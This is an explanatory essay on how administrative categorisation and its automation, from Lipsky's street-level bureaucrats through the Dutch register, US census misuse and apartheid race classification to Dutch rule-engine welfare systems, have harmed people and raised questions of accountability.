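# Street-level algorithms: how automated categorisation in public administration has harmed people, and who answers for it

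## Eligibility, discretion and the officials who apply the rules

Administrative categorisation means assigning a person to an official class, such as eligible, fit for work or high risk, that carries legal or practical consequences. Governments do it whenever they pay a pension, allot public housing or open a fraud inquiry. Clerks and caseworkers once did nearly all of it by hand. Agencies began moving parts of the work into software in the 1960s, and by the 2010s some relied on software to identify supposed cheats and bill people for supposed debts. In Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, this seriously harmed people who had broken no rules. This section explains how officials decide cases and how far rules ever determined their decisions, as background to what went wrong.

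### One claim, from application to appeal

Rosa, an invented claimant, is a part-time school cook who lives with her seven-year-old son. Her country pays single parents on low wages a supplement of up to 600 a month, and the agency takes off half of whatever the parent earns above 400. Rosa earns 800, so she should get 400.

Rosa applies at a counter, where she has to list everyone who lives in her home. Her former partner, Daniel, sleeps on the sofa two or three nights a week so that he can take the boy to school. The clerk can explain whether the agency usually counts this as living there, or can leave her to guess. The agency also wants three payslips, but Rosa has two because her employer lost the third, so an officer must decide whether to accept a bank statement instead. An officer must then categorise her, because the supplement is closed to anyone living with another adult "as a couple",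 a phrase that the legislators left undefined. The officer considers the nights on the sofa, the school run and the groceries that Daniel sometimes pays for, and records Rosa as single.

Calculating the payment is nearly all arithmetic, but someone has had to decide whether the 300 of holiday pay Rosa receives in July counts as earnings. If it does, July's payment drops from 400 to 250. Ten months later the agency reviews her case by data matching, which compares records about the same person in different databases to find discrepancies. The vehicle register lists Daniel's car at Rosa's address. An officer could ignore this, ask her about it, or stop the payments and demand the money back. If the officer stops them and Rosa appeals, a tribunal makes the agency justify its decision, then decides for itself what "as a couple" means when Daniel is staying on a sofa.

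Discretion is the freedom to decide how, or whether, a rule applies to a particular case. Rosa encountered it at every stage, and until the appeal, low-ranking agency staff held most of it.

### Lipsky's theory of front-line work

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal directly with people and have substantial discretion in deciding their cases. They include teachers, police officers, social workers, judges, public lawyers, health workers, and clerks in welfare and housing offices. Lipsky argued that these very different jobs share certain working conditions, which lead the people in them to behave in similar ways. He acknowledged that his theory would not apply everywhere, for example in a legal aid office whose lawyers took only four or five cases at a time.

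Time is short in all of these jobs. Lipsky cites an observer who watched an American court dispose of 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less. He also describes legal aid lawyers who had 80 to 100 clients but were actively working for about a dozen. Hiring more staff helps less than one would hope, because demand grows to meet the supply. Lipsky compares this with the Long Island Expressway, where each new lane attracted enough drivers to bring the traffic jam back.

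The goals are vague as well. A welfare office has to support people's incomes and also reduce their dependence on support, and legislators who could not agree on which matters more have often left the office to decide. It is hard to measure whether an official has treated a client well, so managers count what they can, such as home visits or arrests, and staff learn to produce the numbers managers want. In one of Lipsky's examples, police officers can lower the figures for serious crime by recording burglaries as larcenies.

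Clients cannot go elsewhere, and a person with no other income has little choice about applying for welfare. An agency that treats such people badly loses nothing, since others will take their places in the queue. A welfare office may even be praised for reducing its number of clients.

Lipsky thought that most officials try to do a decent job under these conditions, but that the job in its ideal form is impossible, so they find ways to cope. One way is to ration the service by making it slow, difficult or demeaning to obtain. A New York City welfare office closed its doors at noon to avoid admitting more Medicaid applicants than its staff could process. Seven of the city's welfare centres scrutinised new cases more closely and demanded more documents, which cut their acceptance rate for those cases by 17 percent. Mothers applying for Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then a cash welfare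 programme for poor families, sometimes had to sit through an interview with lawyers and agree to help prosecute the child's father. Many eligible women gave up partway through the process.

Officials can also ration services by not telling people what is available. Lipsky's evidence for this is weaker. He compares a survey in which barely 1 percent of Detroit residents said they needed a lawyer for a domestic matter with the finding that about 40 percent of legal aid clients had first come for help with one. But legal aid clients are not a representative sample of the city, and both figures could be true even if no one had hidden anything.

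Officials under pressure also cope by reducing clients to what Lipsky called "bundles of bureaucratically relevant attributes". Which attributes are relevant depends partly on what the agency has to offer. In one year, Boston's schools assigned 4,000 pupils to classes for the "retarded", the official word of the time, and classified only 70 as emotionally disturbed, though specialists would have expected the two conditions to be about equally common. Lipsky inferred that the difference arose because the city had special classes for one group and not the other, and because of the preferences of the staff who assigned pupils.

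Lipsky explains prejudice in a similar way. Officials with no time need a quick way to divide clients up, and they can draw on stereotypes that are already common in their society. The results can then look like evidence for those stereotypes. If police officers watch black teenagers more closely than other people, they will arrest more of them, and the arrests will seem to justify the closer watch. Lipsky based this argument on observation and other people's case studies. Later experiments measured officials' bias.

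This leads to his best-known claim, that low-level officials make policy. Each official has discretion over individuals, and together their decisions amount to what the agency does. If clerks in most offices tell women in Rosa's position not to bother applying because of the man on the sofa, then single parents with helpful former partners go without the supplement, and for them that is the country's policy, whatever the legislature intended.

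### Whether officials should have discretion

Lipsky doubted that tighter rules would curb officials' discretion, partly because rules can multiply until nobody can enforce them all, which leaves officials to choose among them. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, adopted a rule meant to take the choice of tenants away from its employees. Staff were to offer each applicant a place only in the three projects with the most vacancies, and anyone who refused went to the bottom of the list. The integration plan failed. Many employees wanted to go on favouring elderly, poor white tenants, and they told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies while processing everyone else routinely. Files went missing, and managers of individual projects failed to report vacancies or showed unwelcome applicants only the worst flats.

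Yet the same ingenuity can help people whom a rule would hurt. American veterans' hospitals could treat outpatients only if they were about to be admitted. Doctors seem to have got round this by listing patients as awaiting admission when they had no plan to admit them. Once the hospitals could offer outpatient care openly, the awaiting-admission list at one of them fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients transferred directly to the new outpatient programme. *Betwixt Agency and Accountability* (Gupta, Thakur and Chakrabarti, 2022) describes a similar split during India's pandemic lockdowns, when some police officers arranged relief and safe passage for migrants while others, under the same policy, degraded people who were out looking for essential supplies.

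The political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who spent eight months as a receptionist at an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States, makes a moral case for discretion in *When the State Meets the Street* (2017). He argues that a democratic state owes people efficiency, fairness, responsiveness to their particular needs, and respect when it carries out a policy. These demands often conflict. Writing about the book on the website Rorotoko, he gives the example of a client who opens up about a sensitive problem while the waiting room is full. Hearing the client out is responsive and respectful, but unfair to everyone still waiting. Rule-makers can settle some of these conflicts in advance, but Zacka thinks that trying to settle all of them means prejudging cases they have not seen, so somebody close to the case has to weigh the competing demands.

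Zacka accepts that people do not automatically do this well. On his first morning he had to turn away clients who needed help with heating bills, and found himself telling an angry father that he was just doing his job. That afternoon he became a gatekeeper, when a case manager invited him to send her anyone without an appointment who he thought needed to be seen. He argues that over months and years the strain pushes officials into narrow versions of the role. Some become indifferent, some become enforcers who see cheats everywhere, and some devote themselves to a few clients at the expense of the rest.

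The economist Friedrich Hayek made a classic case against discretion in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He wrote that a free country differs from one under arbitrary government because its government is bound by "rules fixed and announced beforehand", so people can foresee how officials will use their power and plan accordingly. He wanted officials with coercive powers to have as little discretion as possible. He was worried by words such as "fair" and "reasonable" in a statute because they leave the decision to whoever handles the case. He even said that having a rule that applies without exception can matter more than what the rule is.

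In *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek accepted a minimum income for everyone. But he feared a welfare administration that tries to give each person what experts think that person needs or deserves, because its officials would need wide powers to discriminate between individuals. He expected it to grow into an apparatus "before which the individual is helpless", and he thought parliamentary control over it was largely a fiction.

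Rosa's case shows what each side would have to give up. "As a couple" is the sort of phrase Hayek distrusted. Legislators could replace it with a fixed test, such as counting anyone who sleeps at the address three nights a week as a partner. Rosa would know whether she qualified, and no clerk could favour one mother over another. But she would lose her supplement in any week when Daniel stayed a third night, while a married woman whose husband worked away on an oil rig would count as single. How much that matters depends on how many cases the drafters fail to foresee, and on how badly officials behave when left to judge. Those are partly empirical questions, and the answers probably differ between calculating a tax credit and deciding whether a child is safe at home. Gupta and colleagues cite research by Evans which found that care professionals interpreted "need" and "risk" differently when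 deciding which elderly people qualified for help. That is unfair, though it's hard to imagine a definition of need that would prevent it.

Hayek's test requires that rules be fixed and that people be able to know them beforehand. A secret rule therefore fails the test, even if officials apply it with perfect consistency.

### Rule engines, allocation formulas and risk models

Lipsky wrote in 1980 that society was not ready to abandon decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". Agencies have since handed many of these decisions to software. The software falls into roughly three kinds, which fail in different ways.

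A rule engine is software that applies explicit if-then rules written by people. One rule might be that if the claimant is single and earns more than 400, the software subtracts half of the excess from 600. Rule engines are very good at calculation and treat everyone alike, so if a programmer has misread the statute, they make the same mistake for everyone. Someone still has to judge whether Daniel is single. Either an officer types "single" into a box, or a designer has decided in advance what will count as proof of a couple, perhaps a shared address in the vehicle register. Where software decides the routine cases, discretion has moved from officers to the software's designers, which scholars call system-level bureaucracy.

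An allocation formula converts facts about a person into an amount or level of help. Suppose a woman needs care at home. A nurse scores how well the woman can wash, dress and walk, and the formula turns the scores into weekly hours of care. Officials or statisticians have chosen which answers count and how much. The woman gets no hours for a need that none of the questions cover, and a nurse who sees that need may have no power to add any.

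A risk model uses statistics to score people by their estimated chance of an outcome such as fraud or an incorrect payment. Its builders use a computer to find which characteristics went along with bad results in past cases where the result is known, then score current claimants on those characteristics. The agency investigates everyone above some cut-off. Rosa may get a high score because part-time workers with children were often overpaid in the past, so the score is no evidence of anything she did. The known results also come only from people officials chose to investigate, so the data can reproduce the circle that Lipsky described in policing.

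Agencies often combine risk models and rule engines. A risk model might select Rosa for review, and a rule engine then works out her debt. Such a system is called a street-level algorithm when it makes decisions directly about people, and so determines how a policy applies to a particular case. The term is modelled on Lipsky's "street-level bureaucracy".

### Errors, proof and accountability

A false positive is a person wrongly flagged for fraud, error or ineligibility. Fraud checks tend to produce many of them, more because honest claimants far outnumber cheats than because the checks are badly designed. Suppose 100,000 people receive Rosa's supplement and 1 percent of them, or 1,000, are cheating. If a model flags 80 percent of the cheats and only 5 percent of the honest claimants, it flags 800 cheats and 4,950 honest people, so 86 percent of those flagged have done nothing wrong. Whether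 this is tolerable depends on what a flag leads to. An honest claimant may lose an afternoon answering a polite question, but if her payment is stopped, she may be unable to pay the rent.

If the agency does stop Rosa's money, she suffers an exclusion error, which is when someone entitled to a benefit is refused it or loses it. Many such errors are harder to count than hers, because she has a file and an appeal. A mother who gave up at the counter may have left no record, and we cannot tell from New York's 17 percent cut in acceptances alone how many of the people turned away were entitled to help.

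The outcome then depends largely on who bears the burden of proof, the duty to establish a disputed fact. Whoever bears it loses if the evidence is missing. Rosa reasonably bears it when she first applies and has to show what she earns. When the agency later wants its money back, one would expect the agency to show that it overpaid her. But if it sends a letter giving her three weeks to prove that Daniel lives elsewhere, it has shifted the burden to her. If she can't prove it, the vehicle record, which might have justified a question, is enough to create a debt.

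Her protection at that point is accountability, a word people use loosely for almost any good quality in government. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it narrowly. He developed the definition for the institutions of the European Union, but it fits a benefits office just as well. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a particular body, which he calls a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, such as fines, bad publicity or having the forum block or amend the decision. Ombudsmen count as forums even though many of them cannot impose a penalty, because their findings often secure redress anyway. Transparency alone is not enough, because an agency could publish all its software code and still answer to nobody if no forum had the job of examining it.

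Rosa's tribunal meets the definition in her own case, because it can question the agency and restore her payments. It may have no power to ask who decided that a car registration proves two people are a couple, or to make the agency reopen the files of other parents who lost money on the same ground and never appealed. Those parents face an accountability gap, a harm for which nobody has to explain the decision, correct it and bear the consequences.

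## Registers, race classification and welfare inspection, 1930s to 1970

During the twentieth century, governments also sorted people into categories by hand and on paper. People lost their homes or their lives because of these categories, and most of them, unlike Rosa, had no tribunal that could help them.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott explained that states simplify the populations they administer because officials cannot tax, conscript or vaccinate people they cannot find. States impose permanent surnames, standard measures and registers, which record only the few facts an administrator needs. Scott called the result legibility. With a register, for example, a tax collector no longer needs a local guide in a village where people go by nicknames. Scott thought legibility could serve good or bad ends. He reproduced a map that Amsterdam's statistical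 office made in 1941, on which each dot stood for ten Jewish residents. The German occupiers used such information to deport these people, but Scott observed that officials could in principle have used it to feed them.

### The Dutch population register

In the 1930s the Netherlands was completing a register with a card for every resident. H. W. Methorst, who directed the national statistics bureau, wrote in 1938 that it would follow each person "from cradle to grave". He expected it to simplify municipal administration and help social research. According to DataEthics.eu's *Population Improvement 2.0*, J. L. Lentz introduced the personal index card. He later took over the registration office. By early 1941, less than a year after the German invasion, he had adapted the system to keep special registers of Jews and Roma (Seltzer and Anderson, *The Dark Side of Numbers*, 2001).

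*The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) describes how the German administration registered Jews. In January 1941 it ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, and as far as anyone knows, hardly anybody refused. The order produced 160,820 forms. The Nazis classed 140,001 of the people registered as "full" Jews because they had three or more Jewish grandparents. Municipal clerks copied the details onto cards in the population register and sent the forms to Lentz's inspectorate in The Hague. Staff there, with 25 typists from the Jewish Council, made two copies of a card file of the country's Jews. One copy went to the German agency that chose whom to send to the transit camp at Westerbork. The German security police found this process too slow, so they made municipalities hand over their own lists of Jewish residents in 1941 and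 again in 1942. In July 1942 trains began leaving Westerbork for the death camps.

People who stayed at their registered address were easy to find. Those who went into hiding needed false papers, and the Dutch identity card was very hard to forge.

In the Netherlands, only 27 percent of the people whom the Nazis counted as full Jews survived, compared with 60 percent in Belgium and 75 percent in France. The historian Johan Blom attributed the difference mainly to the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy, and above all to the identity card and the nearly complete register. Belgium and France had worse registers, and their people had more of a tradition of evading the government. Seltzer and Anderson also think registration played a critical role. They point out that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that many refugees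 had avoided registering.

Croes disagrees with Blom. He and Peter Tammes compared the surviving municipal lists, which named 126,619 people, with a memorial book of the dead. Clerks had registered Jews in the same way everywhere, yet 20 percent survived in the province of Drenthe and 51 percent in Utrecht. Among towns with at least a hundred Jewish residents, the survival rate ranged from 12 percent in Winschoten to 68 percent in Blaricum. Fewer people survived where more of the local police were pro-German. Croes also thinks historians have underrated the hunt for people in hiding. The security police and their Dutch helpers caught at least 12,000 hidden Jews, compared with at most 8,240 in Belgium, where about as many had hidden. As for the refugees, German Jews on the lists nationally survived no more often than Dutch Jews, though the lists would have missed anyone who had managed not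 to register.

These figures show that registration alone did not determine whether a person survived, but they don't show that its effect was small. Something that is the same in every town cannot explain why towns differ, but it can still raise the death rate in all of them. If every adult in a country smoked, smoking would cause most of the lung cancer but explain none of the local variation. Measuring the register's effect would require comparing similar towns with good and bad registers, and Dutch registers were too uniform for that. Croes allows that registration could make the persecution easier to carry out, and with 140,000 people to find, that may have meant many more deaths.

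### The 1940 census and Japanese Americans

The United States had no population register, but it did have a census. President Taft's proclamation for the 1910 census assured the public that nobody could "be harmed in any way by furnishing the information required". But Anderson and Seltzer (2009) found in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* that officials used the 1910 answers during the First World War to prosecute men who had failed to register for the draft. In 1929 Congress made the promise law, allowing only sworn census employees to see individual returns and barring anyone from using the information to the detriment of the person it described.

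The 1940 US census recorded everyone's race. *Before Pearl Harbor* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2023) quotes a memo that John Franklin Carter, a presidential adviser, wrote three weeks before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, asking for counts of people of Japanese descent in every county. The Census Bureau issued its first special tables two days after the attack. In January 1942 it broke the figures down by census tract, and it later supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. It also sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help the army plan the removal of Japanese Americans. The army forced about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens, from their homes on the West Coast and confined them in camps.

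The block maps contained no names. Seltzer and Anderson use the term mesodata for statistics like these, which cover areas small enough to guide operations on the ground. A law that protects individual answers does not restrict such statistics. Because the removal orders covered everyone of Japanese descent, the army only needed to know which blocks to go to and how many people to expect there.

The bureau's new director, J. C. Capt, wanted to hand over names as well. *Discussion*, by the historian Anderson and the statistician Seltzer, documents his campaign to set aside the confidentiality law, which succeeded when Congress passed the Second War Powers Act in March 1942. The bureau denied for decades that it had ever given out individual records. But in 2007, Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reported that Anderson and Seltzer had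 found memos from August 1943 showing otherwise. The Treasury secretary had asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area, and the bureau had provided them within seven days. The speed made Seltzer suspect that officials had done this before, but the records mention no such list for any other part of the country.

General John DeWitt wrote in the Western Defense Command's *Final Report on the Evacuation of Japanese from Certain Military Areas* (1943) that military necessity had compelled the removal. A federal commission concluded in the 1980s that it had not, and that the government had acted "without individual review or any probative evidence" against the people it confined. The error was treating Japanese ancestry as a sign of disloyalty, so more accurate census figures would have spared none of them. The army could probably have carried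 out the removal without the Census Bureau, though less efficiently. Seltzer and Anderson accept that denying officials such data may not prevent an abuse.

They also asked why able statisticians had volunteered their help, in the United States and in occupied Europe. In the cases they studied, career opportunism and professional zeal seemed to matter more than ideology or fear. Capt fits this pattern rather well. In March 1942 he telegraphed Dedrick, telling him not to let "old Bureau habits" hamper him and reminding him that the bureau should receive public recognition for its work.

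### Race classification in South Africa

South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 required the state to assign every resident a race. Under other laws, that race determined where people could live, work and go to school, and whom they could marry. The main groups were whites, Asians, "natives" (black Africans) and "coloureds", the official word for people of mixed descent. According to Bowker and Star's study of classification systems, *Sorting Things Out* (1999), officials took each person's race from the 1951 census returns and attached an identity number to it. The director of the census could later change an entry he thought was wrong.

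The laws depended on sharp boundaries that nobody could define. The government at first classified people by appearance and "general acceptance" rather than descent, presumably because nearly all white families had some traceable black ancestry. Someone who obviously looked white was classified as white, and someone who obviously did not could never be classified as white. For people in between, a board asked employers, clergy and neighbours how others regarded them.

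Officials examined people's profiles and skin, and used combs to judge their hair. In the pencil test, they stuck a pencil in a person's hair and had the person bend down. If the pencil stayed in, the official judged the hair too woolly for a coloured person and recorded the person as a native. Some officials felt people's earlobes, on the theory that Africans had softer ones, or asked people whether they ate porridge. The average investigation seems to have lasted about twelve minutes.

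Bowker and Star distinguish Aristotelian categories, which have fixed criteria for membership, from prototypical ones, where membership depends on resemblance to a typical example. South African officials classified people by resemblance but enforced the result as if it followed from fixed criteria, and they could appeal to whichever standard suited them. Members of the public occasionally did so too. David Wong, who was born in China to Chinese parents and lived in a white part of Durban, received a white identity card after his neighbours swore affidavits that they accepted him as white. Parliament then amended the act to close this loophole.

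People who objected to their classification had thirty days to appeal and waited fourteen months on average for an answer. They had to prove the classification wrong, and how they lived while they waited could be used as evidence against them. When officials classified a Cape Town family as coloured in 1961, one daughter had to leave her white school. Attending a coloured school would have been evidence that she was coloured, so she studied by correspondence for eight years. The family won their appeal after a stranger lent them 500 rand for it.

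About 100,000 people applied to change category, and the boards approved few of them. A legal scholar found that judges had upheld the board in only one of the ten reported court cases on the merits of such decisions. This suggests that the boards were stricter than even apartheid law required. But people with strong cases and some money are the most likely to reach a court, so we can't infer from these cases how often the boards erred overall.

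Sandra Laing's white parents brought her up as white. In 1966, when she was ten, her boarding school expelled her because officials had reclassified her as coloured, and she could legally go on living with her family only if they registered her as a servant. Her father fought the case up to the Supreme Court. For much of the next two years, she put on her uniform every morning and waited at home. The government then reclassified her as white, but white parents still refused to let her attend school with their children. She later lived with a black man and applied for another reclassification so that she could do so legally. Bowker and Star call this torque, the twisting of a person's life by a classification that does not fit it.

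Black South Africans over sixteen also had to carry a passbook recording their jobs, taxes and permits. One man, recorded as D.L., could not read. He was fined for removing pages from his passbook and went to jail because he could not pay. After his release, he couldn't find work because he had a criminal record. A friend eventually discovered that the printers had left out pages 33 to 48 by mistake. The Supreme Court set his conviction aside on appeal.

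### How far the comparison with benefits goes

What happened to D.L. could have happened under a much less vicious government. An official saw a missing page and treated it as tampering. The conviction was passed from one set of records to another, he lost his freedom and his livelihood, and he could barely afford the only remedy. Benefit systems have gone wrong through the same combination of a coarse category, linked records, severe consequences and weak means of correcting errors.

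A benefits agency generally means to pay the people who qualify, whereas the occupiers of the Netherlands meant to kill the people in their card file, and apartheid's legislators meant to keep most of the population subordinate. This difference in intent can affect whether accuracy helps or harms the people recorded. The Dutch card file was deadly because it was accurate, and more careful clerks would have caused more deaths. Fraud checks do much of their harm by wrongly flagging people, so greater accuracy reduces that harm.

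The remedies also differ. After the war the Dutch authorities removed religion from the population register so that nobody could misuse it. A welfare agency could not delete its claimants' incomes in the same way, because it needs them to pay benefits. Seltzer and Anderson note that even racial data have defenders among vulnerable groups, some of whom want detailed figures as a basis for programmes to redress past discrimination.

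Methorst wanted his register for town clerks and social researchers, but good intentions offer limited protection because the records may outlast them.

### "Man in the house" rules

In the United States in the 1960s, Aid to Families with Dependent Children supported poor children who had lost a parent's care through death, absence or incapacity. Many states also used the programme to police mothers, cutting off families if officials found a man in the house.

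Alabama's rule, in force from 1964, treated any able-bodied man who had a continuing sexual relationship with the mother as a "substitute father" and stopped the children's aid. He did not have to live with the family, as Rosa's partner would, or give the children any money. State officials disagreed on what "continuing" meant. One testified that the couple had to have sex at least once a week, and another thought once every six months was enough. A mother under suspicion had to prove that the relationship was over, with two references from people such as ministers, police officers or grocers. By January 1967 the number of children receiving aid in Alabama had fallen by about 16,000, or 22 percent, though the rule may not account for the whole drop.

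Caseworkers searched homes to enforce such rules. In Alameda County, California, they went out in pairs early one Sunday morning in January 1963. One covered the back door while the other knocked at the front, and then both looked for men in the beds, closets and bathrooms. The county dismissed a blind caseworker, Benny Parrish, for refusing to take part. In 1967 the California Supreme Court held that the searches were unconstitutional and that he was entitled to refuse.

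The Alabama rule reached the US Supreme Court in *King v. Smith* (1968). Mrs Sylvester Smith had four children and earned between $16 and $20 a week as a cook and waitress. Welfare officials in Dallas County had cut off her aid because a Mr Williams visited her at weekends. He had a wife and nine children to support, and Alabama law did not require him to support Mrs Smith's children.

The court ruled unanimously for Mrs Smith. It held that "parent" in the Social Security Act meant someone with a legal duty to support the child, so Alabama could not count a man without that duty as a father and deny the children aid because of him. The state could discourage extramarital sex, but not by withholding money from children. Because the court relied on the wording of the statute, it did not have to decide whether the rule violated the Constitution. In *Wyman v. James* (1971) the court allowed New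 York to end payments to a mother who refused a home visit from her caseworker, partly because the caseworker gave notice and came during the day.

### Goldberg v. Kelly

*King v. Smith* struck down an unlawful category, but officials could still put someone in the wrong category under a lawful rule. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned what they had to do before acting on such a decision. New York City gave recipients seven days' notice before stopping their aid. They could object in writing to a higher official, but could not appear in person until a hearing after the payments had ended. One plaintiff had lost his aid for refusing treatment for drug addiction, though he maintained that he did not use drugs.

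The Supreme Court held that the hearing had to take place before the agency cut off benefits. Justice Brennan, for the majority, reasoned that a person who is wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while waiting to prove it, and that back payments months later do not make up for that. The agency therefore had to give timely notice, with its reasons. Recipients were entitled to present evidence and arguments orally, to confront and cross-examine adverse witnesses, and to bring a lawyer, though the state did not have to provide one. The decision-maker had to be impartial, could not have taken part in the decision under review, and had to rely only on the law and the evidence at the hearing. The decision-maker also had to state the reasons for the decision and the evidence it rested on, but the court did not require a full transcript or a formal legal opinion.

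Justice Black, dissenting, predicted that agencies unable to stop payments quickly would investigate applicants more thoroughly before paying them, so some eligible people would wait longer for help. This was a reasonable worry, given Lipsky's findings on how welfare offices ration their services. The new hearing protected people who already had benefits, but it did not help a mother who had given up applying at the welfare office. The hearing officer also normally could not overturn a rule like Alabama's.

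## Software replaces the case officer, 1960s to 2009

*Goldberg v. Kelly* required American welfare agencies to defend their decision at a hearing before ending anyone's benefits. *Unclaiming and Reblaming* (2019) describes how states then sought ways to distribute benefits with less discretion for officials, and relied increasingly on automated systems. Dutch agencies had begun automating in the mid-1960s. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how two Dutch services, student grants and speeding fines, went from having officials judge each case to having almost no one do so.

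### Student grants

In the early 1960s, an official at the Dutch State Student Grants Department decided whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant. The ministry regarded a grant as more of a favour than a right. Officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and might give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department occasionally saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford one could pay for an education. But officials also knew many of the students, and sometimes rang them or their deans to ask how they were getting on.

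The department installed its first computers to store records and print decisions. Bovens and Zouridis argue that even this limited use created pressure to automate more, because automating one step of a process means standardising the steps before it. To print decisions from templates, staff had to sort the decisions into standard types, which meant assessing applications in a standard way. They then knew exactly which facts they needed and could standardise the forms too. The number of applicants was also growing. By the early 1980s the computer proposed each decision, and in practice the official just pressed a button to accept it.

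Bovens and Zouridis call an agency a screen-level bureaucracy when its officials handle cases through software that largely fixes the outcome. In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in great detail. Clerks now typed students' forms into the computer, which made the decision and printed it. An official considered the case only if the student objected.

Students complained in large numbers, and the clerks disliked what had become conveyor-belt work. Around 1996 the agency reorganised again. Applicants increasingly entered their own data, and the agency linked its computers to tax and municipal records, so it needed fewer and fewer clerks. The remaining staff mostly designed and maintained the software, managed the process, or handled questions and objections. The agency was becoming a system-level bureaucracy. This changed more for the clerks than for the students, because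 officials had not judged ordinary applications for ten years.

### Speeding fines

Until 1990, the Netherlands handled speeding under criminal law. A police officer who stopped a driver could give a warning or write a ticket, depending partly on the impression the driver made. If the driver didn't pay, the case went to a public prosecutor, who could lower the amount or drop the case, and then to a judge. All of them could consider why the driver had been speeding and whether it had put anyone in danger. Drivers who still refused to pay usually got away with it.

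In 1990 the government moved traffic offences into administrative law, so a fine no longer needed a judge. A roadside camera photographed the number plate, police staff entered the data, and computers at a central collection agency sent out the fine. Driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit carried a fixed fine, whatever the circumstances. Prosecutors could previously reduce a fine if the driver showed convincingly that a road sign was missing, but the new law did not let them. Drivers could still appeal to the prosecutor, though few did. At first the agency left its telephone number off the fines because it did not want to hear from the public.

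Speeding suits this treatment better than most matters because a camera can measure a car's speed, whereas no instrument can determine whether Daniel and Rosa are a couple.

### Who holds the discretion

Bovens and Zouridis compare the three kinds of agency as follows.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None, unless someone objects |
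| Main use of computers | Recording data | Assessing cases | Running the whole process and communicating with the public |
| Most important staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Legal rules | Open, with ample discretion | Detailed, with little discretion | Detailed, with no discretion for those who carry them out |
| Boundaries | Strict towards other agencies | Strict within and between agencies | Fluid within and between agencies |

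Bovens and Zouridis expected agencies to move from left to right where the law has an if-then form, which programmers can turn into a decision tree. A law that lists the interests an official should weigh is much harder to program. They thought the move was also more likely if the agency is centrally organised and handles many similar cases, and if managers who want efficiency support its lawyers and system designers. Svensson describes a case that fits the point about central organisation. In the 1980s developers built Tessec, a rule engine for Dutch welfare applications, and several studies found that it could improve decisions. But the municipalities that ran the welfare scheme did not adopt it, and its development stopped. Bovens and Zouridis did not claim that teaching, nursing or policing would go the same way.

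Their most influential claim is that discretion moves to the system designers, who then make policy much as Lipsky's front-line officials did. Designers decide what vague terms mean, such as whether "earnings" includes holiday pay, and which records to link. The designers of the student grant system had to interpret the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation.

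Politicians had approved the budgets and legal changes that made all this possible, but had never explicitly debated whether they wanted it. Bovens and Zouridis therefore proposed that parliament review how agencies translate laws into software. They also wanted agencies to put their decision trees online and to adopt hardship clauses that would let people ask the agency to consider circumstances the software ignored.

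### Whether the decisions improved

Automation removed much of what Hayek had feared in officials. For example, software handled students' cases without an official looking out of the window to see who had come by car. Bovens and Zouridis also thought automation made decisions more lawful, and cited a study by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson of a rule engine that helped officials in one Dutch municipality decide welfare applications.

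Groothuis (2006) reports in *Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision Making by Government Agencies* that she drew 30 decisions at random from the 1,145 that the municipality made on first applications in 1999. She checked each file against the law and found 25 errors. Only one concerned a task that the software fully supported, and the official had probably answered one of its questions wrongly. Eight concerned tasks with no software support. The other 16 concerned tasks that the software only partly supported. In 11 of these, the software had drafted a decision with inadequate reasons and the official had not corrected it. In the other five, the software had drafted a penalty but left the official to consider the claimant's circumstances. The law required officials to do this, but they had not.

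This is decent evidence that officials rely too much on half-finished advice. It is weaker evidence that full support improves decisions, because the sample was small and the software may have fully supported only the easy tasks. The study also had no comparison group of officials working without the software.

Groothuis's second, larger study examined a Dutch ministry that used a rule engine to decide applications for housing aid, three quarters of them with no human involvement. She checked 200 of the 1,031,000 decisions on first applications from a single year and found no mistakes in their content. But 16 of the letters left out steps in the reasoning, which made the grounds for the decision incomprehensible and left recipients no good way to tell whether it was right. At that rate, the ministry would have sent roughly 80,000 such letters that year.

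Officials still use rule engines that leave the final decision to them. In January 2026 the Dutch government's Algorithm Register listed one that has supported welfare decisions in Rijswijk since 2004. According to the entry, its impact on citizens is limited because an employee always makes the final decision. Groothuis's first study gives some reason to doubt that this limits the impact, because employees made the final decisions there too.

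Busch and Henriksen reviewed 44 articles published between 1998 and January 2017. They suggest that using software to steer or replace officials' judgement can strengthen ethical and democratic values, but weaken professional values and those that concern relations with clients. Bovens and Zouridis worried that applying a rule to everyone regardless of circumstances can itself be arbitrary, as when a driver who passed no speed sign is fined the same amount as a driver who ignored one.

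### Chains of agencies

By the time Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens returned to the subject in *Automated Discretion* (2020), Dutch agencies had linked their systems into chains. When a municipality registers a birth, the data go to the Social Insurance Bank, whose computer prepares a child benefit application that the parents need only check. In 2014 the computer made 77 percent of the decisions on these applications. The bank then notifies another agency, whose computers start preparing an application for a means-tested supplement. The tax authority's computers decided about 90 percent of 11 million annual returns, and the resulting income figures went into a national database that other agencies used for their own decisions.

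A mistake can therefore spread well beyond the agency that made it, and it can be hard to undo. Programmers had added to the child benefit and tax systems for so many years that even IT experts could not isolate the rules the systems used to make decisions. When an agency withdrew a decision it had recorded as a code, staff sometimes could not delete the code and could only attach a note about the error.

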